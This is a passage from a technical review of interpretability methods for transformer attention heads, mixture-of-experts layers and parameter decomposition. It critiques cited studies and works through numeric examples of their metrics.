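For example, suppose a property takes the values −1 and +1. The product of its query and key values is +1 for every matched pair and −1 for every mismatched pair, so the difference is 2. Other properties have the same average product in both groups, so they cancel. The number of large singular values of $\Delta C$ gives the dimension of the property's subspace, and the corresponding singular vectors span that subspace among the queries and among the keys.

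Lee and colleagues first trained a single head on an artificial task in which it had to find the item that matched a query in two hidden properties. The method recovered the properties' dimensions as long as the head had enough dimensions for both. Swapping two items' coordinates in both subspaces moved all the attention from one item to the other. When the properties together needed more dimensions than the head had, the head compressed them into overlapping directions and the method failed. Even with enough dimensions, the head split properties with several independent coordinates into their parts. The method finds the property the researcher defined, which isn't necessarily the unit the head uses.

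In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, some attention heads pick out the items of one category, such as fruits, from a mixed list. Fruits, animals, vehicles, drinks and countries each gave a single direction. Swapping coordinates in the five-dimensional space spanned by these directions moved much, but not all, of the attention to an item from the wrong category, so the attention scores must also depend on something else.

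In a second task, the model read a list such as "the hat is in box O, the jam is in box Z" and had to identify which box an object was in. Heads can find the right box from the object's place in the list or from its identity. Place took up two or three of the 128 dimensions, and identity usually took up nine or ten. The direction for place also worked for objects that hadn't appeared in the data used to find it. Swapping both kinds of information moved most of the attention, while swapping random subspaces of the same size did almost nothing.

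The same subspaces split a head's score into a part due to place, a part due to identity and an unexplained remainder. Showing the remainder is useful because it is easy to forget when a method only lists successful pairs. But where the subspaces overlap, the method attributes the shared part to whichever property is removed first. It also can't discover a head's function without a hypothesis about what to look for.

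### From pairs to rules

In *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) wanted descriptions of attention features that hold beyond one prompt. They trained an SAE on the output of every attention head in GPT-2 small and used existing SAEs for the inputs. For each output feature, they looked for key features that the OV circuit turns into that output feature, and for query features that make the head attend to those keys. One first-layer feature had "If" as its strongest key and "then" as the matching query, which gives the rule that the feature fires on "then" after an earlier "If".

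The number of feature pairs is a serious obstacle. A dictionary with 32,000 features allows about a billion pairs per head. If only 20 features are active on each token, one head still has 400 active pairs for every two tokens, or about 200 million over a text of 1,000 tokens. Friedman and colleagues kept 100 key features per output feature and 100 query features per key, which left 10,000 pairs to rank. To measure how concentrated a feature's attention is, Liu and Deng add up only its ten strongest scores in each head of the next layer.

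A strong pair weight can also be meaningless. Interference weights like those Turner and colleagues studied are a particular risk because a head's query and key space has far fewer dimensions than the residual stream. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of the fixed weights between features went unused over millions of tokens because the features they connect were never active together. A list of rules taken from the weights alone may therefore include patterns that never occur in real text.

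Friedman and colleagues found that about 100 rules described most features well, though the results were worse in later layers. They tested whether the rules could separate the 100 texts that activated a feature most strongly from 100 texts that didn't activate it at all. This is easier than predicting weak activations or classifying texts that almost fit a rule.

The most useful result concerns what stops a feature from firing. The researchers' example is a head that promotes "English" after a Canadian city followed by "speaks", but not if the city is Montreal. To see how the softmax produces such an exception, suppose "Toronto" has a score of 2 and contributes +1 to the "English" feature per unit of attention, "Montreal" has a score of 3 and contributes −0.5, and a neutral token has a score of 0 and contributes nothing:

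| Cities in the text | Attention on "Toronto" (total) | Attention on "Montreal" | Input to the "English" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toronto | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Toronto and Montreal | 0.26 | 0.71 | −0.09 |
| Toronto twice and Montreal | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.13 |

"Montreal" switches the feature off, mostly by taking attention away from "Toronto". A second "Toronto" switches it back on, so the head in effect compares how often each city appears. Friedman and colleagues found that suppression by a distracting word was common even in the first layer, and they isolated a few cases of counting. Someone who looked only at the texts that activate the feature most strongly would probably miss both effects, because those texts tend not to contain the distracting word.

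The QK and OV circuits of a head can use different features. For example, a head might attend to the previous token because of its position and copy the information that it is an adjective. A simple two-part rule fits such a head less well because it assumes that the same feature attracts attention and matters for the output.

### Transcoders for queries, keys and values

Ordinary SAE features have to reconstruct the whole residual stream, including information that attention never uses. nuppal (2026), in *Tracing Feature Circuits*, instead trains separate transcoders for the queries and the keys of each layer in GPT-2. Both read the stream, and their training target is the attention pattern of every head in the layer. A query feature $p$ has an output vector $u^{Q}_{p,h}$ for each head $h$, and a key feature $q$ has a vector $u^{K}_{q,h}$. Apart from bias terms, the imitation's score is

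$$\hat s_{ij}^{\,h}=\frac18\sum_{p,q}z^Q_p(i)\,z^K_q(j)\;\big(u^{Q}_{p,h}\cdot u^{K}_{q,h}\big)$$

The 8 is the square root of the head's 64 dimensions. Each transcoder has about 10 to 20 active features per token, so a score is a sum over at most a few hundred feature pairs, each with a fixed weight. A third transcoder replaces the value circuit and a fourth replaces the feed-forward layer, so sparse features stand in for all the main operations of GPT-2.

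Giving queries, keys and values their own units matches the architecture more closely than training an SAE on attention outputs. But these units still imitate the original computation, as feed-forward transcoders do, so they could be unfaithful in the same ways. Jacobian alignment would be a stricter test of faithfulness than comparing attention patterns.

### Is the head the right unit?

All of these methods except the query and key transcoders explain one head at a time. There is good reason to treat a head as a unit, because it has its own softmax. Swapping parts between two heads with different attention patterns changes the layer's output.

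The claim is weaker when heads have similar attention patterns. If two heads have the same attention pattern, only the sum of their OV matrices matters, and the way the network divides that sum between them is arbitrary, so a single head can be too small a unit. A head can also be too large a unit, because it can carry up to $d_h$ independent kinds of information with one attention pattern.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, call this attention superposition, by analogy with superposition in neurons. They hypothesize that the real units of attention each read and write something simple, that one head contains several of them, and that one unit may be spread over several heads. They describe a constructed example in which five known units share two heads. They also cite researchers who could not interpret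 more than 90% of the heads they studied in GPT-2, although such failures may have causes other than superposition.

There is good evidence that attention heads have several functions. Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", also copy words and complete acronyms. *Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) found that heads known for a single function, such as copying a name to the end of a sentence, contain several subfunctions along separate singular directions. Researchers can therefore use singular vectors to divide a head into smaller parts as well as to explain its attention scores.

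In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) examined heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku on a broad range of text instead of one task. A head that they had earlier studied for its part in tracking line width had several distinct behaviours. In another case the original description was too narrow, because the mechanism that selects the answer to a multiple-choice question also selects items in many other kinds of text. A head that seems to do several jobs in its examples may therefore do one general job, and the same can be true of a neuron that seems polysemantic.

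### Low-rank sparse attention

He and colleagues built a replacement for the attention layer, called low-rank sparse attention or Lorsa, to separate these units. It has thousands of small heads, each of which reads one direction $w_v$ and writes one direction $w_o$:

$$z_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,(w_v\cdot x_j),\qquad \text{output of the small head}=z_i\,w_o$$

On each token, only the $K$ heads with the largest $z_i$ are active. Training minimises the difference between the sum of their outputs and the original layer's output. Lorsa therefore does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for a feed-forward layer.

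| | Pythia-160M, original layer | Pythia-160M, Lorsa | Llama 3.1 8B, original layer | Llama 3.1 8B, Lorsa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 12 | about 6,000 | 32 | about 32,000 |
| Independent QK circuits | 12 | 96 | 32 | 256 |
| Heads active per token | 12 | 64 | 32 | 128 |
| Parameters per layer | 2.25 million | 18 million | 64 million | 512 million |

Ideally, each small head would have its own simple QK circuit, but giving the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original model greatly increased the error. He et al. therefore kept the original number of dimensions and saved parameters by having groups of 64 or 128 heads share one QK circuit. Such a group is almost the same as an ordinary head whose output directions switch on and off separately.

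Lorsa left 11.3% of the variance unexplained with freely trained QK circuits and 12.4% with the original model's QK matrices held fixed. He et al. take the difference as evidence that Lorsa learns something about where to attend that the original matrices don't contain. But the difference is small, so much of Lorsa's accuracy seems to come from splitting up the OV side without changing the attention patterns.

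The resulting heads are often specific. In Llama 3.1 8B, three of them fetch the first number in "36+62=". One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way. Other heads attend to one topic, such as the presidency, from every later token in the text.

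In Pythia-160M, one Lorsa head repeats the word "you" in sequences that have occurred before. Its output comes about equally from two original heads, both of which continue repeated sequences. This could be superposition, or harmless sharing that arises when two heads have similar attention patterns. He and colleagues report in their main text that about 25% of the learned units are spread over several original heads, but their detailed count gives about half, with a quarter of all units combining two heads and another quarter combining three or more.

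Lorsa heads are about as interpretable as the features of SAEs trained on attention outputs. In 24 comparisons across the layers of Pythia-160M, Lorsa scored significantly higher on an automated interpretability measure in six and SAEs in three, with no significant difference in the other 15. Lorsa has higher reconstruction error, but like a transcoder it has the harder task of predicting a layer's output from its input. Each Lorsa head has one attention pattern and one QK circuit, even if it draws on several original heads, whereas an SAE feature that draws on several heads has several patterns to explain.

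*Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a public tool that combines the two approaches for Qwen3-1.7B. Its graphs contain transcoder features for the feed-forward layers and Lorsa heads for attention. For each Lorsa head, the tool lists the query and key features that contribute most to its attention, separately and in pairs.

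Methods differ on whether sparse units for attention can cross heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) uses a transcoder for the image-and-text model CLIP with a separate encoder for each head, so that features don't mix heads. By contrast, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) builds QK circuits from pairs of weight pieces that can span several heads.

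Lorsa's heads share QK circuits, so it is doubtful that one can understand each head independently. Most of the heads never activate, and neither do most features of SAEs trained on the same outputs, which wastes much of the computation. Lorsa and SAEs tend to make errors on the same tokens and in similar directions, so Lorsa may miss much of what SAEs miss. Lorsa also handles one layer at a time, so it can't recognise a unit spread over several layers. Early attempts to find Lorsa heads that feed the queries or keys of later heads failed, although induction depends on such a connection.

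## Experts and routers as units

A Lorsa layer has to learn which few of its small heads should run on each token. A mixture-of-experts layer already has a router that chooses which experts run, so its experts look like ready-made units that need no extra training and add no reconstruction error. Such units would be useful because, in the one transcoder for such a layer that Shabalin and Piotrowski examined, features matched only about a quarter of the layer's neurons.

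Experts vary greatly in size, however. An expert in Mixtral-8x7B has 14,336 neurons, more than a whole feed-forward layer of Llama 3.2 3B, while an expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B has 768. An expert is a useful unit for interpretation only if its neurons do related work, or if the tokens routed to it have something in common. Two studies from 2026 tested this, partly on the same models, and came to opposite conclusions.

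### Neurons inside experts

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, compared six mixture-of-experts models with six dense ones. They used sparse probing, which tests how many neurons it takes to recognise a concept. For each of 58 concepts, such as verbs, LaTeX fractions and Boolean values in code, they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them examples of the concept. They picked the $k$ neurons whose average activity differed most between the two halves, and trained a simple classifier on those neurons alone. Its score, F1, combines precision $P$ (the share of its positive answers that are right) with recall $R$ (the share of the true examples that it finds):

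$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

In the best experts, one neuron was often nearly as good as 64, while a single neuron in a dense model did much worse. OLMoE-1B-7B also beat OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token, so the advantage doesn't come from parameter count alone. Models with sparser routing scored higher. For example, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs eight of its 128 experts, did better than Mixtral, which runs two of eight, though the two also differ in training data and expert size.

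The comparison favours experts in two ways. First, Herbst and colleagues tested each expert only on the tokens that the router sent to it, which can unbalance the sample. If 95% of those tokens are verbs, a classifier that always predicts "verb" has a precision of 0.95, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.97 without using any neuron. The same classifier would have an F1 of 0.67 on the balanced sample for a dense layer. Unless the researchers rebalanced the samples afterwards, which they don't mention, a high score at $k=1$ could come from a clean neuron or from the router. Second, the score ignores the verbs that the router sent to other experts.

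The other advantage comes from reporting the best result over every layer and every expert, because OLMoE-1B-7B has 1,024 experts to choose from, while OLMo-7B has 32 layers. An average OLMoE expert receives 625 of the 5,000 tokens, which leaves about 156 for the test, compared with 1,250 for a dense layer. If every expert and every layer had a true accuracy of 80%, the best expert would score about 90% by chance and the best dense layer about 82%, assuming the same test tokens are used to choose the winner and to score it. Herbst and colleagues want an upper limit on how cleanly a model represents each concept, so picking the best expert makes sense, but the final score should come from fresh data.

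Both problems get worse as routing becomes sparser, because each expert receives fewer tokens and there are usually more experts. These problems could therefore explain part of the trend with sparsity. A fairer test would use all 5,000 tokens and set an expert's neurons to zero for any token that isn't routed to it.

Some independent evidence supports the link between routing and clean neurons. In the toy networks of *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025), ten experts share 100 features. Experts that gave more features their own direction generally ran less often overall, but much more often when those features were active. However, Cammarata's audit found that most neurons in the dense Qwen3-32B have one main function, so clean neurons may not require experts.

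### One sentence per expert

Herbst and colleagues then described whole experts. An expert's effect on a token depends on its router weight and the size of its output, so they ranked texts by the product of the two, $g_i\lVert \mathrm{FFN}_i(x)\rVert$. They gave a language model 20 of the highest-ranking texts for an expert, along with the tokens that the expert promoted most, and the model wrote a one-sentence description. A second model used the description to distinguish ten more of the expert's high-ranking texts from ten that belonged to other experts. The F1 score on this task was above 0.8 for most experts in the tested layers of three models.

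The descriptions are often narrow. One expert in OLMoE closes LaTeX brackets, another completes chemical suffixes such as "-amine", and one in Qwen3-30B-A3B handles the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts perform fine-grained tasks, and that earlier researchers were wrong to look for broad subjects or simple types of token.

Descriptions can fail by being too narrow. For one OLMoE expert, 11 of the 20 texts contained "i.e.", so the model described it as an expert for abbreviations, but it also continued "An" to "Answers", "j" to "jungle" and "D" to a file path. After seeing words like "defeat" and "prevail", the model wrote that another expert predicts verbs of achievement, but that expert handled verbs of all kinds. That description matched none of the wrong texts, but it also matched only one in ten of the right ones.

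To check that experts affect the output, the researchers wrote new sentences from the descriptions. For example, an expert for common phrases should run on the last "the" in "We need to address the elephant in the room" and promote "room". In most such tests, the expert was among the eight that contributed most to the expected word. But OLMoE runs only eight experts per token, so almost any selected expert that helps at all would pass. On sentences written for other experts, the router left the expert out 80% of the time, compared with 87.5% for a random choice of eight from 64. The test therefore mainly confirms that the descriptions predict routing, and provides less evidence of what the expert does once it runs.

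A measurement on OLMoE is further evidence for fine-grained tasks. Herbst and colleagues grouped the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the words each expert promotes differ from its layer's average. In late layers the difference was largest with 5,000 clusters, as expected if experts promote specific words rather than whole subjects. However, splitting clusters into smaller ones can never reduce this kind of difference, so some of the increase would appear for almost any expert.

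### What sends a token to an expert

Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, started from the router. They asked which features of a token make the router pick a given expert, and whether those features have a common subject. An expert gets a token if its score $s_i$ is higher than $\tau_i$, the $K$-th highest score among the other experts. Its margin is

$$m_i(x)=s_i(x)-\tau_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer runs the four experts with the highest scores, and the other experts' best scores are 3.0, 2.5, 2.2 and 1.9. An expert with a score of 2.1 is selected, with a margin of 0.2 over the expert scoring 1.9. If one feature of the token contributes 0.5 to that margin, removing it would make the margin −0.3, and the expert would drop out. Lasy and colleagues used derivatives to estimate such contributions for SAE features. For each expert, they looked for features that contribute much more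 on tokens routed to it than on other tokens.

Lasy and colleagues took the 20 most predictive features of each expert, had a language model describe them, and sorted the descriptions of all features into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert had one coherent subject, its 20 features should fall into a single cluster. If the features had nothing in common, they would fall into about $50\,(1-0.98^{20})\approx16.6$ clusters. An expert's features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in the last layer of OLMoE. Lasy and colleagues use the term superposed specialisation for experts that combine unrelated subjects, such as one that handles both C preprocessor directives and herbs and spices.

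The result is clearly far from one cluster, but it is harder to judge how far it is from chance. The figure of 16.6 assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal clusters would lower it. The researchers also assigned each feature to at most one expert, although gpt-oss-20b sends every token to four experts. An expert's list therefore leaves out features that matter more to another expert, and some of these may show what the listed features have in common.

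A simpler test supports the same conclusion. Lasy and colleagues ran about 10 million tokens from 16 sources, such as scientific papers, legal texts and code, through gpt-oss-20b. Most experts received each kind of text roughly in proportion to its share of the total, though a few received far more of certain kinds. This is evidence against specialisation by broad subject, but it doesn't rule out finer specialisation.

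### Why an expert might mix subjects

One reason to expect mixed experts, according to Lasy and colleagues, is interference. As in superposition, features that are rarely active together can share neurons, so a router can reduce interference by sending unrelated subjects to the same expert and spreading related ones over several.

Features that are rarely active together can still be closely related. "Monday" and "Tuesday", for example, almost never describe the same token, so they could share an expert with little interference. They probably also need similar processing, which would be a reason to keep them together. The argument includes the drawbacks of putting similar features in one expert but omits this benefit.

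Their other reason is load balancing. Training usually includes a penalty that keeps a few experts from taking all the tokens, for example

$$N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i\,p_i$$

where $N$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the share of tokens that go to expert $i$, and $p_i$ is the average probability that the router gives it. With four experts, the sum is 1 if all get equal shares and 4 if one gets everything. Suppose a training batch contains only medical text. A single medical expert would then incur the highest penalty, so the router learns to spread medical tokens over all the experts, each of which must also handle other subjects.

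This argument works only if each batch covers few subjects. OLMoE was trained on batches of 4 million tokens, which probably contain thousands of documents on many subjects, so the argument is weak for that model unless the load-balancing penalty was applied separately to small parts of each batch. Comparing models trained with balancing over small and large groups of text would test the argument directly.

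### Two ways of scoring an explanation

RouterInterp, the method of Lasy and colleagues, describes an expert through its 45 most predictive features. For each feature, a language model sees texts where the feature is active and the expert runs, and texts where the feature is active but the expert doesn't run. It combines them into one description, which may list several unrelated uses. A second model then judges 15 texts with tokens that went to the expert and 85 without. The researchers also applied the method of Herbst and colleagues and a simple list of the 100 tokens that most often reach each expert:

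| Explanation | Mean F1, gpt-oss-20b | Mean F1, OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| RouterInterp | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| Method of Herbst and colleagues | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| List of common tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Always answering "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Herbst and colleagues had reported scores above 0.8, but the two tests differ, and F1 depends on the share of right texts in the test. A description that accepts 80% of the right texts and 20% of the wrong ones has an F1 of 0.8 when there are ten of each. With 15 right and 85 wrong texts, it accepts 12 right and 17 wrong, and its F1 falls to 0.55. The rest of the drop may come from the choice of texts and from a stricter judge. Herbst and colleagues tested their descriptions on texts where the expert had its strongest effect, while Lasy and colleagues used any text with a token routed to the expert.

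RouterInterp improves on the token list but leaves much of the routing unexplained. In one version on gpt-oss-20b, precision was 0.47 and recall 0.64, so more than half of the texts the judge accepted were false positives. A classifier that uses the SAE features directly does better, with an F1 of 0.73 in a middle layer, so turning the features into words loses information. The quality of the SAE also matters. In the layer where the SAE reconstructed the residual stream worst, the classifier scored 0.44, below the 0.56 of a classifier that used the stream's largest raw coordinates.

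### Whether the studies conflict

The two studies are compatible on the neurons inside an expert. Lasy and colleagues accept that an expert may represent each of its features cleanly even though the router sends it tokens for many unrelated reasons. The studies disagree about whether one short description can cover an expert. If an expert does one thing strongly and many others weakly, Herbst and colleagues will mostly see the strong one, while Lasy and colleagues will see them all. Lasy and colleagues' broader sample is the right one for predicting when an expert runs, and it is evidence against describing an expert in a single sentence.

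The studies also define similarity differently. An expert that closes brackets in LaTeX, Python and ordinary prose does one job if judged by its output, but the features that route tokens to it could still fall into several clusters by subject. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether experts group tokens by meaning or by the operation they need. One could test this by checking whether the same neurons process tokens from two of an expert's unrelated subjects. If they do, the expert has a general function that the clusters don't capture; if not, it contains several functions, and its neurons are better units.

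An expert can be useful for controlling a model even if it does more than one thing. Lasy and colleagues mention research in which a model kept most of its coding ability after losing half its experts, and other research in which switching off a few experts turned refusals on or off. They argue that such results show that an expert takes part in a task, but don't show that it does only that task.

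### Sets and paths of experts

Since several experts run on each token, the unit could be the whole set. With the set fixed, a layer of Qwen3-30B-A3B is an ordinary gated network with 6,144 neurons, apart from the weights on the experts' outputs. Texts on different subjects that share one expert may also use different sets of the other seven. But choosing eight of 128 experts allows about 1.4 trillion sets, so nobody could describe them all, and most will never occur in any test text. Treating each set as a separate unit would also ignore their overlap, since each set differs from 960 others by only one expert.

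Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, follow a token through several layers instead, recording only the highest-scoring expert in each. They first split the layer's input into two perpendicular parts:

$$x=x_{\text{vis}}+x_{\text{blind}},\qquad e_i\cdot x_{\text{blind}}=0\ \text{ for every expert } i$$

The router's scores are the dot products $e_i\cdot x$, so only $x_{\text{vis}}$, the component of $x$ in the span of the vectors $e_i$, can affect them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, this span has at most 128 of the 2,048 dimensions. The router's weights determine the span, so separating $x_{\text{vis}}$ from the rest of $x$ requires no training or data.

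Across six models, the visible part predicted the current layer's top expert with about 99% accuracy and the next layer's with about 35%. The blind part predicted the next layer's top expert with 65–75% accuracy. Ye and colleagues infer that each layer turns information its own router ignores into a signal for the next router. The visible part also carries some information forward, since 35% is far above the few percent expected from guessing.

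They then followed about 10 million tokens in English, Chinese and Spanish through nine middle layers of gpt-oss-20b. Tokens that took the same path often had related meanings, even in different languages. One path contained "overseas" and two Chinese words for it, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish word for fat. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, colons took different paths in times of day, in Python type annotations and before lists.

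To find out where this grouping comes from, they clustered tokens by each part of the stream over the same nine layers. Ten tokens from a cluster included an average of 4.3 distinct tokens when clustered by the visible part, 1.1 by the blind part and 1.4 by the whole stream. The visible part groups different words with similar roles, while the blind part mostly groups copies of the same word. The visible part isn't easier to interpret, though, since an automatic judge rated nearly all the clusters of every type as interpretable.

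As with sets, there are too many possible paths, since choosing one of 32 experts nine times gives about 35 trillion. A path also leaves out three of the four experts that gpt-oss-20b runs in each layer, and those three together may have a larger effect than the one it includes. Ye and colleagues didn't test the effect of changing a token's path, so paths have so far served only to sort tokens, without evidence that they are units of the computation.

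### Experts with one neuron

If ordinary experts are too large, one can train a model with smaller ones. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, reduce each expert to a single neuron, which reads along one direction and writes along another. Their router turns the token into a vector of 64 numbers, measures the angle between it and a learned vector for each expert, and runs the experts with the smallest angles. The learned vectors therefore show which experts lie close together.

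Ternovtsii and Bilak read the ten tokens that each of these experts' output vectors promotes most. About 15% of the 8,192 experts had a single clear subject, such as numbers or European capitals. Another 8% seemed to turn one kind of thing into another, 12% promoted very common tokens and debris, and 65% were moderately polysemantic. These results don't support the paper's description of the experts as "monosemantic by construction". Reading and writing along one direction doesn't guarantee one meaning, since ordinary ReLU neurons do the same and can be polysemantic.

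Experts with clear labels affect the output as those labels suggest. Replacing the output vector of one place-name expert lowered the probability of place names by 46% on relevant prompts and changed nothing on control prompts. Blocking an expert for time words lowered the probability of those words by 34%. Blocking a random expert had no effect, but that is a weak control because only about 12 of 1,024 experts run in each layer. Moving the router's vector towards the time expert raised the probability of time words from 0.17 to 0.49. This also changes which other experts run, so the effect isn't due to that expert alone.

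A companion paper, *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026), reports a perplexity of 33.9 for the model, compared with 32.8 for the same kind of experts with an ordinary router. An ordinary dense model with the same amount of computation per token reached 34.5, so using single-neuron experts did not worsen perplexity at equal computation. A dense model with the same number of parameters reached 29.4, but its feed-forward layers did about 93 times as much computation per token. All these models have about 80 million parameters and were trained on Wikipedia text, so the differences in perplexity could be quite different for a large model.

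### Many more experts

*Monet*, by Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), also builds sparse units into the model from the start of training, to avoid the reconstruction error of an SAE. According to Ternovtsii and Bilak, it has about 262,000 experts, formed by combining smaller parts. For instance, pairing each of 512 first halves with each of 512 second halves gives 262,144 experts, so the number of parameters grows much more slowly than the number of experts. Lasy and colleagues cite *Monet* as evidence that routing becomes easier to interpret with many more experts, as one would expect if experts mix subjects because there are too few of them.

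Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, aim for wide layers with few active neurons. Their router favours the experts in which the fewest neurons would be active. They report performance comparable to dense models and better interpretability than SAEs on chess and ordinary text. They also report lower perplexity than GPT-2, which is an easy standard for a model trained in 2025. Lasy and colleagues object that the approach needs more experts than is efficient for a given amount of computing power. Developers would therefore have to give up some performance for interpretability, unless the trend towards more and smaller experts makes such designs efficient.

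### Converting a dense layer into experts

The mixture of decoders of Oldfield and colleagues needs no new language model. It imitates a trained dense layer, as a transcoder does, but each of its units is a whole matrix:

$$\mathrm{MxD}(x)=\sum_n a_n\,W_n z=\Big(\sum_n a_n c_n\Big)\odot(Dz),\qquad W_n=\mathrm{diag}(c_n)\,D$$

Here $z$ holds the activations of a hidden layer of the original width, and all of its units may be active. The weights $a_n$ come from a router that activates only a few experts. All experts share the matrix $D$, and expert $n$ multiplies each coordinate of $Dz$ by the corresponding entry of $c_n$. If $Dz=(2,-1,3)$ and the only active expert has $a_n=1$ and $c_n=(1,0,2)$, the output is $(2,0,6)$.

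Sharing $D$ lets the layer have many experts with relatively few parameters. For GPT-2, the layer has 21,490 experts and 37.7 million parameters, whereas separate output matrices would need about 51 billion. Each expert can still have the full rank of $D$.

Oldfield and colleagues compared the design with transcoders on four models of up to 3 billion parameters. At every level of sparsity, the mixtures increased the language-modelling loss less than plain or skip transcoders did, with equal or fewer parameters. Their reconstruction error was up to ten times smaller. Mixtures that kept the original layer's smooth or gated nonlinearity were much more accurate than those that used ReLU.

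However, the experts only matched transcoder features at detecting known concepts and steering text, so they were not clearly easier to use. One expert also tended to become a shared expert, while the others computed what was specific to each token. Oldfield and colleagues could train the layer without a shared expert, with a small loss in accuracy.

As with mixtures of linear transforms, counting active units makes the layer look simpler than it is, and knowing when an expert runs doesn't explain what it computes. The numbers in $c_n$ also rescale individual coordinates of the residual stream. These coordinates are arbitrary, and rotating the stream would change which experts the method can choose from.

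## Decomposing the parameters themselves

Parameter decomposition splits the network's own weights into pieces that add up to the original weights, whereas the mixture of decoders only imitates a trained layer. The original architecture could therefore run any selection of these pieces as its weights. Researchers also don't have to decide in advance whether the units should be neurons, heads or experts, because a piece can span all of them.

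Many decompositions add up to the original parameters. A singular value decomposition does, and so does a single "piece" consisting of the whole network, as Lee Sharkey points out in a podcast interview (AXRP, episode 41, 2025). The methods therefore add the conditions that the network should need only a few pieces on any input and that each piece should be simple.

### From whole-network pieces to rank-one pieces

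*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition. Each piece was a vector with one entry per network parameter. For each input, the method estimated how much each piece contributed, added up the $k$ most important pieces and ran the network again with only those. Training pushed the second output towards the original. The approach worked on toy networks, but every piece took up as much memory as the whole network.

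*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) used much smaller pieces, each a rank-one part of a single weight matrix. A second network predicts which pieces are needed for each input, so $k$ doesn't have to be fixed in advance. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) adapted this method to text and tried it on a toy model of induction heads and on GPT-2 small.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues at Goodfire decomposed a complete language model for the first time, though a small one. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

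### How VPD works

VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one subcomponents and a remainder:

$$W=\sum_{c=1}^{C}u_c v_c^{\top}+\Delta$$

Subcomponent $c$ reads along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so mechanisms can overlap as features do in superposition. The remainder $\Delta$ makes the sum exact. VPD never counts it as needed, and a penalty keeps it small.

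A second network then gives every subcomponent a causal importance $g_c$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. A value of 1 means that the subcomponent is necessary there, and 0 means that removing it should make no difference. The importance network is a transformer that takes as input the inputs to all the weight matrices at once. It also uses later tokens, which is useful because a key matters only if a later query attends to it.

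To test the predicted importances, VPD runs the model with weakened subcomponents. Each one gets a strength, or mask, $m_c$:

$$m_c=g_c+(1-g_c)\,r_c,\qquad W'=\sum_c m_c\,u_cv_c^{\top}+r_\Delta\,\Delta,\qquad 0\le r\le 1$$

A subcomponent can run at any strength from $g_c$ to 1, so one with $g_c=1$ always runs at full strength. Training penalises the KL divergence between the masked model's predictions and the original model's.

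VPD chooses some sets of the numbers $r_c$ at random, as the stochastic method did, and others with an adversary, an optimiser that adjusts them to make the predictions as wrong as possible. The adversary is there because random draws can miss serious faults. Suppose that 1,000 supposedly unneeded subcomponents each change a logit by 0.01, half of them upwards and half downwards. Random masks typically change the logit by about 0.09 in total, but removing only the subcomponents that push it downwards raises it by 5. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained without the adversary, an adversary could afterwards find masks that made the reconstruction worse than random.

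The same example shows why a decomposition shouldn't have to be perfectly robust. The 1,000 small effects could be interference between circuits that the model isn't really using on that input, and a good description would leave them out. The researchers therefore evaluate a decomposition by making the adversary use the same masks for every text in a batch, so it has to look for faults that many texts share.

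Two further losses favour descriptions with few, simple parts. The minimality loss sums $|g_c|^p$ over all subcomponents and positions. During training, $p$ falls from 2 to 0.4, which brings the sum closer to a count of the needed subcomponents.

This count doesn't help separate two unrelated mechanisms that share one rank-one subcomponent. If the model needs that subcomponent at eight positions, splitting it into two that are each needed at four leaves the count at eight. The frequency loss therefore adds a term close to $s_c\log_2(1+s_c)$ for each subcomponent $c$, where $s_c$ is the number of positions at which the model needs it. This term is $8\log_2 9\approx25.4$ for the combined subcomponent and totals $2\times4\log_2 5\approx18.6$ for the two separate ones, so splitting them now lowers the loss.

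### Why the pieces must be removable in any combination

A weaker test would remove all the unneeded pieces at once. As with circuits, this can miss effects that cancel, so a spurious decomposition can pass. For example, a layer might have one weight, $y=2x$, and a dataset of two texts. A spurious decomposition could include a piece A for text 1 and a piece B for text 2, each of weight 2, and a piece R of weight −2 so that the three sum to 2. Only A would be labeled as needed for text 1, and only B for text 2.

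| Pieces left on for text 1 | Total weight | Output |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | right |
| A, B and R | 2 | right |
| A and B | 4 | wrong |
| A and R | 0 | wrong |

The trick works because B and R cancel, and it extends to a dataset of any size. One fits a separate piece to each text so that it reproduces the model's output on that text, then adds a last piece that cancels the surplus. The result is a lookup table that, as Bushnaq and colleagues note, could be built without looking inside the model and would be useless on new text. It passes the weaker test perfectly, but it fails as soon as an unneeded piece stays on without the piece that cancels it.

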